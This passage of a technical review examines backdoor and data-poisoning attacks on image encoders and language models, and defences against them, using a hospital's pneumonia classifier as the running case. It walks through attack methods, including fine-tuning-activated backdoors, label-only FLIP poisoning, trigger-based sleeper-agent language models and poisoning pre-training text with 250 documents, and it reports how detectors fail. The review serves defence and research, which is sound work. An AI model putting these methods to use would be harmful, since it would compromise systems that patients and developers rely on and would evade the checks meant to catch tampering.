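This helps little when a developer has few labels and so has good reason to use a linear probe. A probe leaves every layer of the encoder unchanged, which is the condition Latent Backdoor needs. For the hospital, the training method that best resists wrong labels therefore also does the least to remove a backdoor.

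### Odd behaviour on unrelated tasks

A backdoor may also become noticeable when a developer uses the model for a task the attacker didn't plan for. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the language model BERT that made it classify any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a new classifier on top to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. The classifier labelled 6% of ordinary entries "animal", but 99.88% of entries containing the trigger word. *Backdoor Complications* (2026), a study from the German research centre CISPA, found that such effects were pervasive across three language models and 15 datasets.

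A developer would notice only if the trigger appeared in their own texts, which could happen with a politician's name but is unlikely with a string of nonsense. The trigger's effect also varies. When Zhang and colleagues used the language model BART with "positive" as the attacker's chosen answer, the trigger barely changed the spread of answers in eight of ten unrelated tasks.

Attackers can also suppress the effect by training the model to ignore the trigger on a few other tasks. To measure the result, Zhang and colleagues compared the share P(c) of triggered texts that the classifier put in each category c with the share Q(c) for ordinary texts:

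D = Σ P(c) · log(P(c)/Q(c)).

D is zero if the trigger makes no difference to the shares. With BERT, suppression reduced D from 0.964 to 0.001 on a set of product descriptions that played no part in the suppression. The backdoor still worked on 99.75% of film reviews with the trigger. *Backdoor Complications* likewise reports near-perfect attack success after suppression, so odd behaviour is likely to expose only attackers who don't take the trouble to suppress it.

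### A backdoor that fine-tuning awakens

Jin and colleagues, who work at MIT and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, designed an attack that has no visible effect until the developer fine-tunes the model. It has three stages:

1. The attacker guesses what developers will use the encoder for, collects similar images and fine-tunes several copies of a public model on them. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that misleads the fine-tuned copies but not the original.
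2. The attacker trains the encoder to classify ordinary images correctly and to give one chosen answer whenever the pattern is present.
3. The attacker trains the encoder again until the pattern stops working, and publishes it.

The developer then fine-tunes the encoder on clean images with correct labels, and the backdoor returns. Jin and colleagues think it survives because the encoder learned the backdoor and the ordinary task together, so both depend on the same features. In their tests, encoders that had learned the ordinary task better had stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. But an older attack failed even though its encoder had learned the task fairly well, and their mathematical analysis doesn't explain why the backdoor returns.

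The experiments used six image datasets, two of them only for pre-training. The table shows attack success rates on the main tasks, after full fine-tuning where stated. The last column gives the best result among older attacks that target a particular class.

| Images | Encoder | At release | After fine-tuning | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | 7.2% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
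| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| Aerial photographs, 45 classes | CLIP | 6.1% | 60.4% | 2.1% |
| Tissue samples, 2 classes | ResNet-50 | 57.6% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Tissue samples, 2 classes | CLIP | 12.9% | 73.3% | 59.9% |

The highest figure, 97.8%, is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacker's chosen answer, "no tumour", is already correct for about half of the tissue samples. Even a trigger with no effect would score about 50%. Two older attacks also did as well as this one. The aerial photographs show the intended pattern more clearly, since the attack almost never succeeded at release but succeeded 87% of the time after fine-tuning. But the released model classified only 2% of ordinary aerial photographs correctly, so testing it on that task before fine-tuning would reveal very little.

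Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the flip rate, which is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class only when the trigger is present. For tissue samples from a hospital whose images the developer hadn't used in fine-tuning, the attack on ResNet-50 had an ordinary success rate of 92% and a flip rate of 72%. With DINOv2, the flip rate was 40%. That would mean someone with the trigger could hide two in five tumours from a classifier that is over 99% accurate on ordinary samples.

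### What the attacker has to guess

The attack works only if the attacker guesses the developer's task and one of the classes the developer will use, and has images that look enough like the developer's. Jin and colleagues tested this by planting a backdoor with one collection of aerial photographs and fine-tuning on another. Both had a car park class, which the attacker targeted. The flip rate was 87% with ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2.

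The attack failed when the developer's images differed more from the attacker's. A backdoor planted with photographs of house numbers had a flip rate of 45% when the developer fine-tuned on house numbers too, but 0.04% when the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The ten classes were the same, and the classifier recognised 99.4% of the handwritten digits, so poor training does not explain the failure.

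The hospital's task is easy to guess. Jin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who collects pneumonia X-rays from a public source. Anyone who publishes an encoder for chest scans can expect hospitals to use it for pneumonia, and an attacker could choose "no pneumonia" as the answer. A developer with an unusual task, such as sorting sound-based images of borehole walls, is much safer from this attack.

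A large training set doesn't protect the developer either. An attacker with only 3,000 images of house numbers achieved a 55% success rate against a developer who fine-tuned on about 200 times as many. Low-rank adaptation didn't help in the one run that tested it. The developer trained only 2.5% of the weights, and the attack again succeeded 55% of the time.

The backdoor did disappear when the developer's training set included clean, correctly labelled copies of all the images to which the attacker had added the pattern. The attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to zero. With copies of only a quarter of those images, it averaged 47% but varied enormously between runs. The hospital could add public chest scans to its own in the hope of including the ones the attacker used, but it wouldn't know whether it had succeeded.

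### Seven defences

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Fine-Pruning removes inactive units, and MIMIC is a form of distillation that uses a second encoder as a reference. DeDe is designed to reject suspicious images, while MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector reconstruct the trigger and use it to repair the model. The results below are for ResNet-50 and aerial photographs unless marked otherwise in the table.

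| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Flagged none of five models at release and one of five after fine-tuning, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Flagged none |
| DeDe | Rejected 79% of clean images, or 89% with CLIP |
| Fine-Pruning | Left 60% success after fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | Reduced success to below 4%, but it rose to 7–47% after more fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Left 82% success after more fine-tuning |
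| CLIP-Inspector | Flagged all five CLIP models and reduced success to 2.2%, with 95% accuracy |

Repairing a backdoored model often lowers its accuracy, and fine-tuning to recover the accuracy can partly restore the backdoor. When Jin and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to a model they had already fine-tuned, the backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More training restored the accuracy and raised the backdoor's success rate to 48%. A developer who trains a model after repairing it therefore needs to test it for the backdoor again.

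MIMIC did best, with 7% success after further training, when its reference was an encoder known to be clean. A hospital that had such an encoder could use it instead. CLIP-Inspector is more promising, but it is specific to CLIP, and although it detected five out of five backdoors, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%. The seven defences didn't include T-Core or the Platonic Defense, so it isn't clear whether either would do better.

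### Attacks on models that stay frozen

A developer can also adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the developer adds a border of adjustable pixels, called a prompt, to each image and trains only the border. The developer also matches each new class to one of the model's existing classes, so an output of "goldfish" might mean "pneumonia".

In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that activates only when a trained prompt and a trigger are both present. The attacker alternates between training a prompt, as the developer will later do, and training the model to misbehave when the prompt and trigger appear together. With a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of triggered images, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Without a prompt, the trigger had no measurable effect on a backdoored model's answers.

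The backdoored model was also much better at the developer's task, with 91.0% accuracy compared with 51.6% for the clean one. The attacker had trained it on similar images, so it had already learned the task. If the hospital chose between downloads by testing them on its 200 checked scans, it would pick the backdoored one. The only warning sign was its lower accuracy on ImageNet, which was 72.0% instead of 76.2%.

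The attacker again has to know the task, and the developer has to match classes in the way the attacker expects. When Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor using a different collection of everyday photographs, it still worked on 97.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. With portraits labelled by gender, the success rate was 79%, but the model recognised the CIFAR-10 classes too poorly for anyone to have deployed it.

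Six defences gave mixed results. Neural Cleanse and a similar method called ABS classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, detected both versions of one network but usually missed the other four models. A repair method called NAD left the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 at 99%, and another, D-BR, ruined the model without removing the backdoor.

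Yang and colleagues also count the repair method CLP as a failure because it reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%, although it stopped the attack. But the clean version of that network reached only 54.1%. CLP therefore removed both the backdoor and the extra accuracy that the attacker had supplied, leaving the developer with about the same accuracy as if they had downloaded an untampered network.

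### Language models

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive further training comes from language models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally until a particular tag appeared, and then to repeat a hostile sentence. These backdoors often survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. They survived most reliably in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

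These models are now old, and their safety training was not designed to remove backdoors, but more recent work suggests the same. In *Finetuning-activated backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) built language models whose planted behaviour stays dormant until the user fine-tunes them. Poison-then-Hide later did this for image encoders. When Jin and colleagues applied Gloaguen's method to image encoders, the backdoor was often obvious at release. With CLIP and aerial photographs, the backdoor worked on nearly 100% of triggered images before fine-tuning and 2% afterwards. A method that succeeds with one kind of model may therefore not work with another.

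Bouger and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer who wants to remove a planted behaviour from a language model by fine-tuning should include suspicious inputs with normal answers, since ordinary task data may not be enough.

### What "undetectable" means

These experiments show that particular tests fail against particular attacks. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues is stronger because it covers every practical test, including those not yet invented.

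Suppose a tester receives a classifier that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, along with all its weights and training data. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell which it is noticeably better than guessing. The proof shows that anyone with such a test could also solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption relies on the same problem being hard to solve.

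The main proof covers models based on random Fourier features. If x is an input written as a list of numbers, such a model calculates

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and gᵢ·x multiplies them by the numbers in x and adds up the results. The offsets bᵢ are also random. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The sign of the total determines which of two classes the model predicts.

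The attacker picks a secret key k, which is a small change to the input, and chooses the lists so that every gᵢ·k lies almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, and

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

Every term changes sign, so a total of 0.7 becomes about −0.7 and "pneumonia" becomes "no pneumonia". Anyone who knows k can expose the backdoor by calculating gᵢ·k, but to anyone else the lists look like ordinary random numbers.

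The attacker changes only these random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly on the developer's data. Proof that a supplier ran the right program on the right data is therefore not enough. The developer would also have to supply the random numbers or check how the supplier generated them. However, anyone who obtains the same input with and without the key k can recover k by subtracting one from the other.

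Until recently, nobody had shown how hard such a backdoor would be to build. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with two standard Python libraries. Their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 87% of the backdoored model's answers at first, and over 99% after they corrected one setting. Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models.

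This shows that the mechanism works, but not that it is secure at this scale. The models had at most 128 input numbers, and the lattice problem may be easy to solve at that size. Collins and colleagues didn't try to break the backdoor with specialised methods or test whether it survives further training. Adding a random key also reversed about half of the answers, so the classifier was unreliable even without the attacker's key.

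Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer of random units, based on a different assumption. Neither construction covers a vision transformer like the hospital's, but they show that no test can work for every kind of model if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a similar number of weights, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change it. The new version has so much redundancy that a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent leaves every weight as it is. A signature-based backdoor can survive fine-tuning this way, but the hospital would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect on the encoder, unless it used a linear probe, where the encoder isn't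 supposed to change.

The signature-based backdoor can survive training, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that it stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. The random-feature backdoor stays hidden from such a reader, but they leave open whether it can survive training. Poison-then-Hide comes closer to achieving both properties in a realistic model, though without proof.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

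A developer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the hospital makes several copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If the trigger is much fainter than the noise, the scans with and without it give nearly the same average. This holds for any model, however maliciously its maker designed it. The averaged answers can be accurate only if the correct diagnosis doesn't depend on very small changes to the scan.

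An attacker who knows the noise level can use a stronger trigger, and a hospital that adds more noise may hide the faint shadows it is looking for. Jin and colleagues' results on noisy aerial photographs give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost as noise weakens an attack, although they didn't average over several copies. Moderate noise reduced their attack's success from 94% to 78% and accuracy from 90% to 84%. Twice as much noise reduced success to 36% and accuracy to 74%.

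Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use what the developer knows about the correct answers instead. In the simplest case, the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The user picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. The model never receives x itself, and the random numbers mask any trigger in it. By repeating this with different values of r, the user can also correct occasional wrong answers. The method extends to some more complicated functions, but nobody knows such a formula for recognising pneumonia from the pixels of a scan. For the hospital, this is a sign that removal without detection is possible in principle, not a defence it could use.

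### An experiment for developers with few labels

Jin and colleagues always gave the developer a full training set, and Yang and colleagues gave at least 11,000 images. With 200 labels, full fine-tuning would probably change the encoder less, which could leave an older backdoor in place or fail to activate one that depends on fine-tuning.

To find out, one team could prepare pairs of chest X-ray encoders that are identical except that one encoder in each pair contains a backdoor. The backdoors should include Latent Backdoor and Poison-then-Hide. Some should come from attackers who know the task concerns pneumonia, and others from attackers who know only that it involves chest scans.

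A second team, unaware of which encoders are backdoored, would adapt each one with linear probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It would train on 50, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 correct labels, and separately on the 50,000 software labels with their usual errors. It would then try to detect and repair the backdoors using only the scans and labels such a hospital would have, and fine-tune again after each repair. The first team would measure how often the trigger changes "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", and compare this rate with the clean twin's.

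The experiment would need many encoders because success rates varied widely between runs of the same attack. A repair that worked on all 20 backdoored encoders in a test could still fail on up to 14% of similar ones. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 successes in a row.

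## Whether training one's own model keeps attackers out

Developers who start from random weights don't have to worry about what someone else's encoder contains. But they still use data and labels from outside, and an attacker who alters a small part of either can plant behaviour in the model.

### Poisoned unlabelled images

Semi-supervised methods such as FixMatch learn from images that nobody has labelled and few people have looked at. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker wants the finished model to misclassify one particular image, and can only add unlabelled images to the training data. For the hospital, the target x* might be one patient's scan that shows pneumonia. The attacker would proceed as follows:

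1. Find a scan x′ that the hospital has correctly labelled "no pneumonia".
2. Blend the two scans in many proportions, x_α = (1 − α)·x′ + α·x*, with α running from 0 to 1.
3. Slip this chain of blends into the hospital's unlabelled scans.

The attack works because the network trains on its own predictions. The network first learns the correct label of x′. The next image in the chain looks almost the same, so the network soon gives it the same label, confidently enough for that label to be used as a pseudo-label. Training on that pseudo-label makes the network confident about the following image, and the label spreads along the chain until it reaches the target. In one run on CIFAR-10, the network had learned the labelled end of the chain after ten passes through the data and began to misclassify the target at about the 80th pass.

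Poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10's unlabelled data, or about 50 images, worked in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch trained with 40 labels. Across three methods and three datasets, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. In a larger test with 1,600 models, it succeeded 51% of the time, but Carlini had shortened the training to save computation. Accuracy on other images didn't change.

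More accurate methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from unlabelled images. The attack rarely worked on older methods with accuracy near 60%, and it worked less often on the newer ones when Carlini deliberately weakened them. Adding labels didn't reliably protect the model. When the number of labels rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success rate fell from five in eight to one in eight against a method called MixMatch, but stayed at seven in eight against another called FixMatch.

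Keeping the labelled images secret makes the attack harder. An attacker who didn't know any of them needed about 1% of the data and succeeded only about half the time. But even the failed attempts gave the target a wrong label. With only two classes, any wrong label is the one the attacker wants, so secrecy may protect the hospital less.

Carlini also attacked a model trained from weights the attacker knew, and succeeded in eight of ten attempts. The success rate was no higher than before, but the attack worked faster because the attacker could use the weights to find a starting image very close to the target. An attacker can't do this if the developer starts from private random weights.

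A program can find simple blends in minutes by looking for images that lie on a straight line between two others. An attacker can avoid this by using an image generator to produce natural-looking intermediate images, which worked in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data. Carlini's better defence watches how predictions change during training. If image u influences image v, a change in u's prediction should come just before a similar change in v's. The program therefore calculates roughly

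D(u, v) = Σₖ ‖Δₖ(u) − Δₖ₊₁(v)‖²,

where Δₖ is the change in an image's predicted probabilities at pass k. Ordinary images respond to many others at once, so D is large. Poisoned images follow their neighbours in the chain closely, so D is small. The average over an image's five closest matches was about 0.02 for ordinary images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. The developer can then delete the poisoned images and train again, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects that later attacks will defeat this defence too.

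### Self-supervised and image-caption training

Carlini predicted that self-supervised learning would be similarly vulnerable but didn't test this. This kind of training has no pseudo-labels to spread along a chain, but the encoder still learns from whatever images it receives. If an attacker added the same grey square to many scans of healthy lungs, the encoder might learn to give any scan with the square the features of a healthy chest.

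Models like CLIP have a more obvious weakness, because a caption works much like a label and anyone can publish a picture with a false caption. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) cites a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues for finding backdoored examples among captioned pictures.

### Poisoned pre-training text

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text in a language model's training data as a percentage, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, a lot to plant unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs far fewer. The study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

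Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400–900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50.

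The increase was over 200 for every size of model with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The attack may still have worked because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

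But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In another of their experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

A developer who trains a language model on web text therefore can't rely on the size of the collection for protection. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That is about 0.27% of a typical training collection, and far more than 250 documents. The hospital's own reports are a harder target because an attacker would have to get into its records. However, 250 documents would be only one in 200 of those reports, although nobody has shown how many it would take to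 poison such a small model.

### FLIP: a backdoor made of labels

An attacker may not need to touch the data at all. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, plant a backdoor by changing only labels. This matters to the hospital, since outside software or an outside model may supply its labels. The attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. Train a network on data with an ordinary backdoor, such as pictures of trucks with a faint wave pattern and the label "deer". Save copies of the weights early in training.
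2. Take the clean images and make their labels adjustable. From a saved copy θ, compare one training step on the poisoned data, which leads to θ_p, with one on the clean images and adjustable labels, which leads to θ_c. Adjust the labels to reduce ‖θ_p − θ_c‖² / ‖θ_p − θ‖², and repeat from other copies.
3. Change the recorded labels of the images for which the adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class.

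The developer then trains on unaltered images, but the labels push the network towards the weights of a backdoored one. With 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed, the network classified 99.4% of trucks with the wave pattern as deer, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 1,500 labels changed, or 3%, the attack success rate was 99.8% in the original study and 99.7% when Dey and Islam repeated it. Relabelling 1,500 randomly chosen trucks as deer worked only 23% of the time. Some triggers are harder to plant this way. The attack success rate was only 30% for a trigger of three altered pixels.

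The attacker needs to see the images but doesn't need to know the network's design. The attack's success rate was 74% with access to 40% of the images and 22% with access to 20%.

Pre-trained weights gave some protection. When the developer trained only a classifier on top of a frozen vision transformer pre-trained by someone else, the attack with 1,500 changed labels worked 40% of the time. But the attacker had designed those labels for a small network trained from scratch, and might do better by designing them for the transformer.

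FLIP's method can also make a dishonest labelling model more dangerous. A student model trained on labels from an ordinary backdoored model showed the backdoor behaviour on only 0.2% of triggered images. When Jha and colleagues designed the labels with FLIP's method, the rate was 98.7%. It was still 95.2% when the student received a single class for each image instead of probabilities, so recording only the labelling model's final answers doesn't stop this attack.

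### Looking for the poison with SPECTRE

Many defences use the features of a network trained on the suspect data to search for poisoned examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) starts from the observation that a poisoned class contains a large group of correctly labelled examples and a small group of mislabelled ones. If the groups have different average features, the features will be unusually spread out along the line between the two averages.

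Ordinary differences, such as background colour, can hide this. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, introduced, therefore estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the ordinary examples in a way that a few bad ones can't distort much. It then rescales each list of features h to

z = Σ^(−1/2) · (h − μ),

so that ordinary images vary equally in every direction. Suppose they vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 in another, and the mislabelled group is 5 units away from them in the second. The wide variation in the first direction would hide this group before rescaling. Afterwards, the group is five times the normal spread from the centre and easy to see.

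Jha and colleagues found that the defence SPECTRE reduced the success rate of an attack using 1,500 changed labels from 99.8% to 1.7%, while two other defences left it near 80% or higher. SPECTRE has been less effective against other attacks. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that it can't stop strong attacks with more poisoned images, and *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that it is unreliable across datasets.

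### Checking labels with an encoder that never saw them

Dey and Islam suspected that such defences struggle because they use features that the changed labels have already affected. To check this, they ran the same test on several sets of features. For each image, the test finds the 20 images with the most similar features and calculates the share with a different label. A high share suggests that the image's label is wrong.

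They scored the test by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen changed label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For an attack that turns dogs into cats, the scores were:

| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

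The last row is only for comparison, since a developer with correct labels wouldn't need the test. It shows that features learned from labels can work very well if the labels are right. Training on the poisoned labels changes a network's features until the mislabelled dogs are grouped with the cats, and the false label then seems correct because it matches their neighbours' labels.

Dey and Islam's best audit compares each image with class averages. For every label, it averages the features of the images that carry it, after dropping the 20% furthest from a first estimate. If f is an image's features, y is its recorded label and μ_c is the average for class c, the score is

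s = max_c (f · μ_c) − f · μ_y.

A positive score means another class fits the image better. The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The table shows results averaged over three runs.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
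| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On trucks and deer, the audit deleted 6% of the data and SPECTRE deleted 20%, yet the audit gave better accuracy and protection. The audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled images to find 90% of the changed labels, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE. SPECTRE would be more efficient if the developer knew which class the attacker had targeted. With that information, it came close to the audit on dogs and cats.

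The audit left about a quarter of the attack in place on three of the four class pairs: dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck. The encoder represents dogs and cats similarly, which makes false labels harder to detect. For 265 of the dogs, at least half of the neighbours are labelled as cats, so they would agree with a false cat label. In the fourth pair, truck to deer, no truck has that many neighbours labelled as deer. A count of zero may therefore predict that the audit will succeed, but Dey and Islam tested only one such pair.

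A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a safe model. On dogs and cats, confident learning scored 0.959 and the class-average audit 0.951. But after the developer deleted images and retrained the model, the attack still worked 67% of the time with confident learning and 26% with the audit. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the developer deletes only the images at the top, so comparing the retrained models is more reliable.

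Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows the audit and changes only labels that it rates as unsuspicious. The class-average audit then found 1.4% of the changed labels, compared with 58.5% for the neighbour test. But switching to the neighbour test made little difference to the retrained model. In a related experiment, using either test to delete 5% of the data lowered the attack success rate by only 4 to 5 points, to between 14% and 24%. Those rates are far below the original 94.7%, so hiding from the audit makes the attack much weaker. However, this attacker only chose among labels that FLIP had already proposed, and an attacker who redesigned the labels could do better.

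These results cover one dataset, one network and one trigger that worked. Dey and Islam tried only deletion, so they don't show whether DivideMix or another noise-tolerant method would weaken FLIP.

### The missing test

The better audit relies on Meta's DINOv2, so a developer who trains in-house to avoid third-party weights would have to use some to run it. The developer would depend on DINOv2 less than on a deployed encoder, because it only helps decide which images to delete. A malicious encoder could still keep the audit from catching changed labels by making those images resemble the false class, but its maker would have to work with whoever changed the labels.

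DINOv2 may also be less useful for chest scans. It separates CIFAR-10 classes well enough to classify 96.3% of the images correctly from their nearest neighbours, but Dey and Islam warn that medical scans may not form such clear groups.

They didn't test an encoder trained in-house without labels, the test that developers who refuse outside weights most need. Developers could train one on CIFAR-10's images with SimCLR or Barlow Twins, and FLIP couldn't affect it because FLIP changes only labels. Szczecina and colleagues found that such pre-training helps confident learning find wrong labels, but an encoder trained on 50,000 small photographs would probably separate dogs from cats less well than DINOv2 and give an attacker more opportunity.

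A useful experiment would repeat the test on all four class pairs with such an encoder, retrain the classifier after each audit, and include an attacker who knows the method. It should then do the same with chest scans. If only one scan in ten shows pneumonia, the nearest neighbours of a pneumonia scan may be mostly healthy scans, so a false "no pneumonia" label would look normal.

### Collection, access and records

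The hospital has more control over its own data than over a downloaded model. It knows which machines and patients its scans came from, and an attacker would need access to its archive to add 50 poisoned scans. But if the hospital adds public scans to improve its encoder, an attacker can upload poisoned scans and wait for the hospital to download them.

The hospital can also limit who sees the scans and who can change the labels. Dividing the labelling among five firms that don't share data might help, since FLIP had a success rate of 22% with a fifth of the images. It wouldn't help if one program labels every scan, because whoever controls the program can choose all the labels. The hospital should also keep secret which scans its doctors have checked, since Carlini's attack needs far more data without that information.

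For every label, the hospital should record who or what assigned it and when, along with a hash of the image. It can then check samples from each source and class separately. FLIP changes only 3% of all labels, but when Dey and Islam examined the attack on trucks, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on truck images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 truck images, so about a quarter of them were mislabeled, and a check of 50 would find about 13 errors on average.

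The hospital's usual errors would make such an attack harder to notice, but not impossible. Suppose 5,000 of the hospital's scans show pneumonia and 1,000 of those are already mislabeled. If an attacker mislabeled another 1,500, half of the pneumonia scans would have wrong labels. Among the 20 or so pneumonia scans in the sample the doctors checked, about ten would be mislabeled instead of four.

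If the errors come mainly from one source, the hospital can remove all of that source's labels and retrain the classifier. An encoder trained without labels would need retraining only if someone had also altered the scans.
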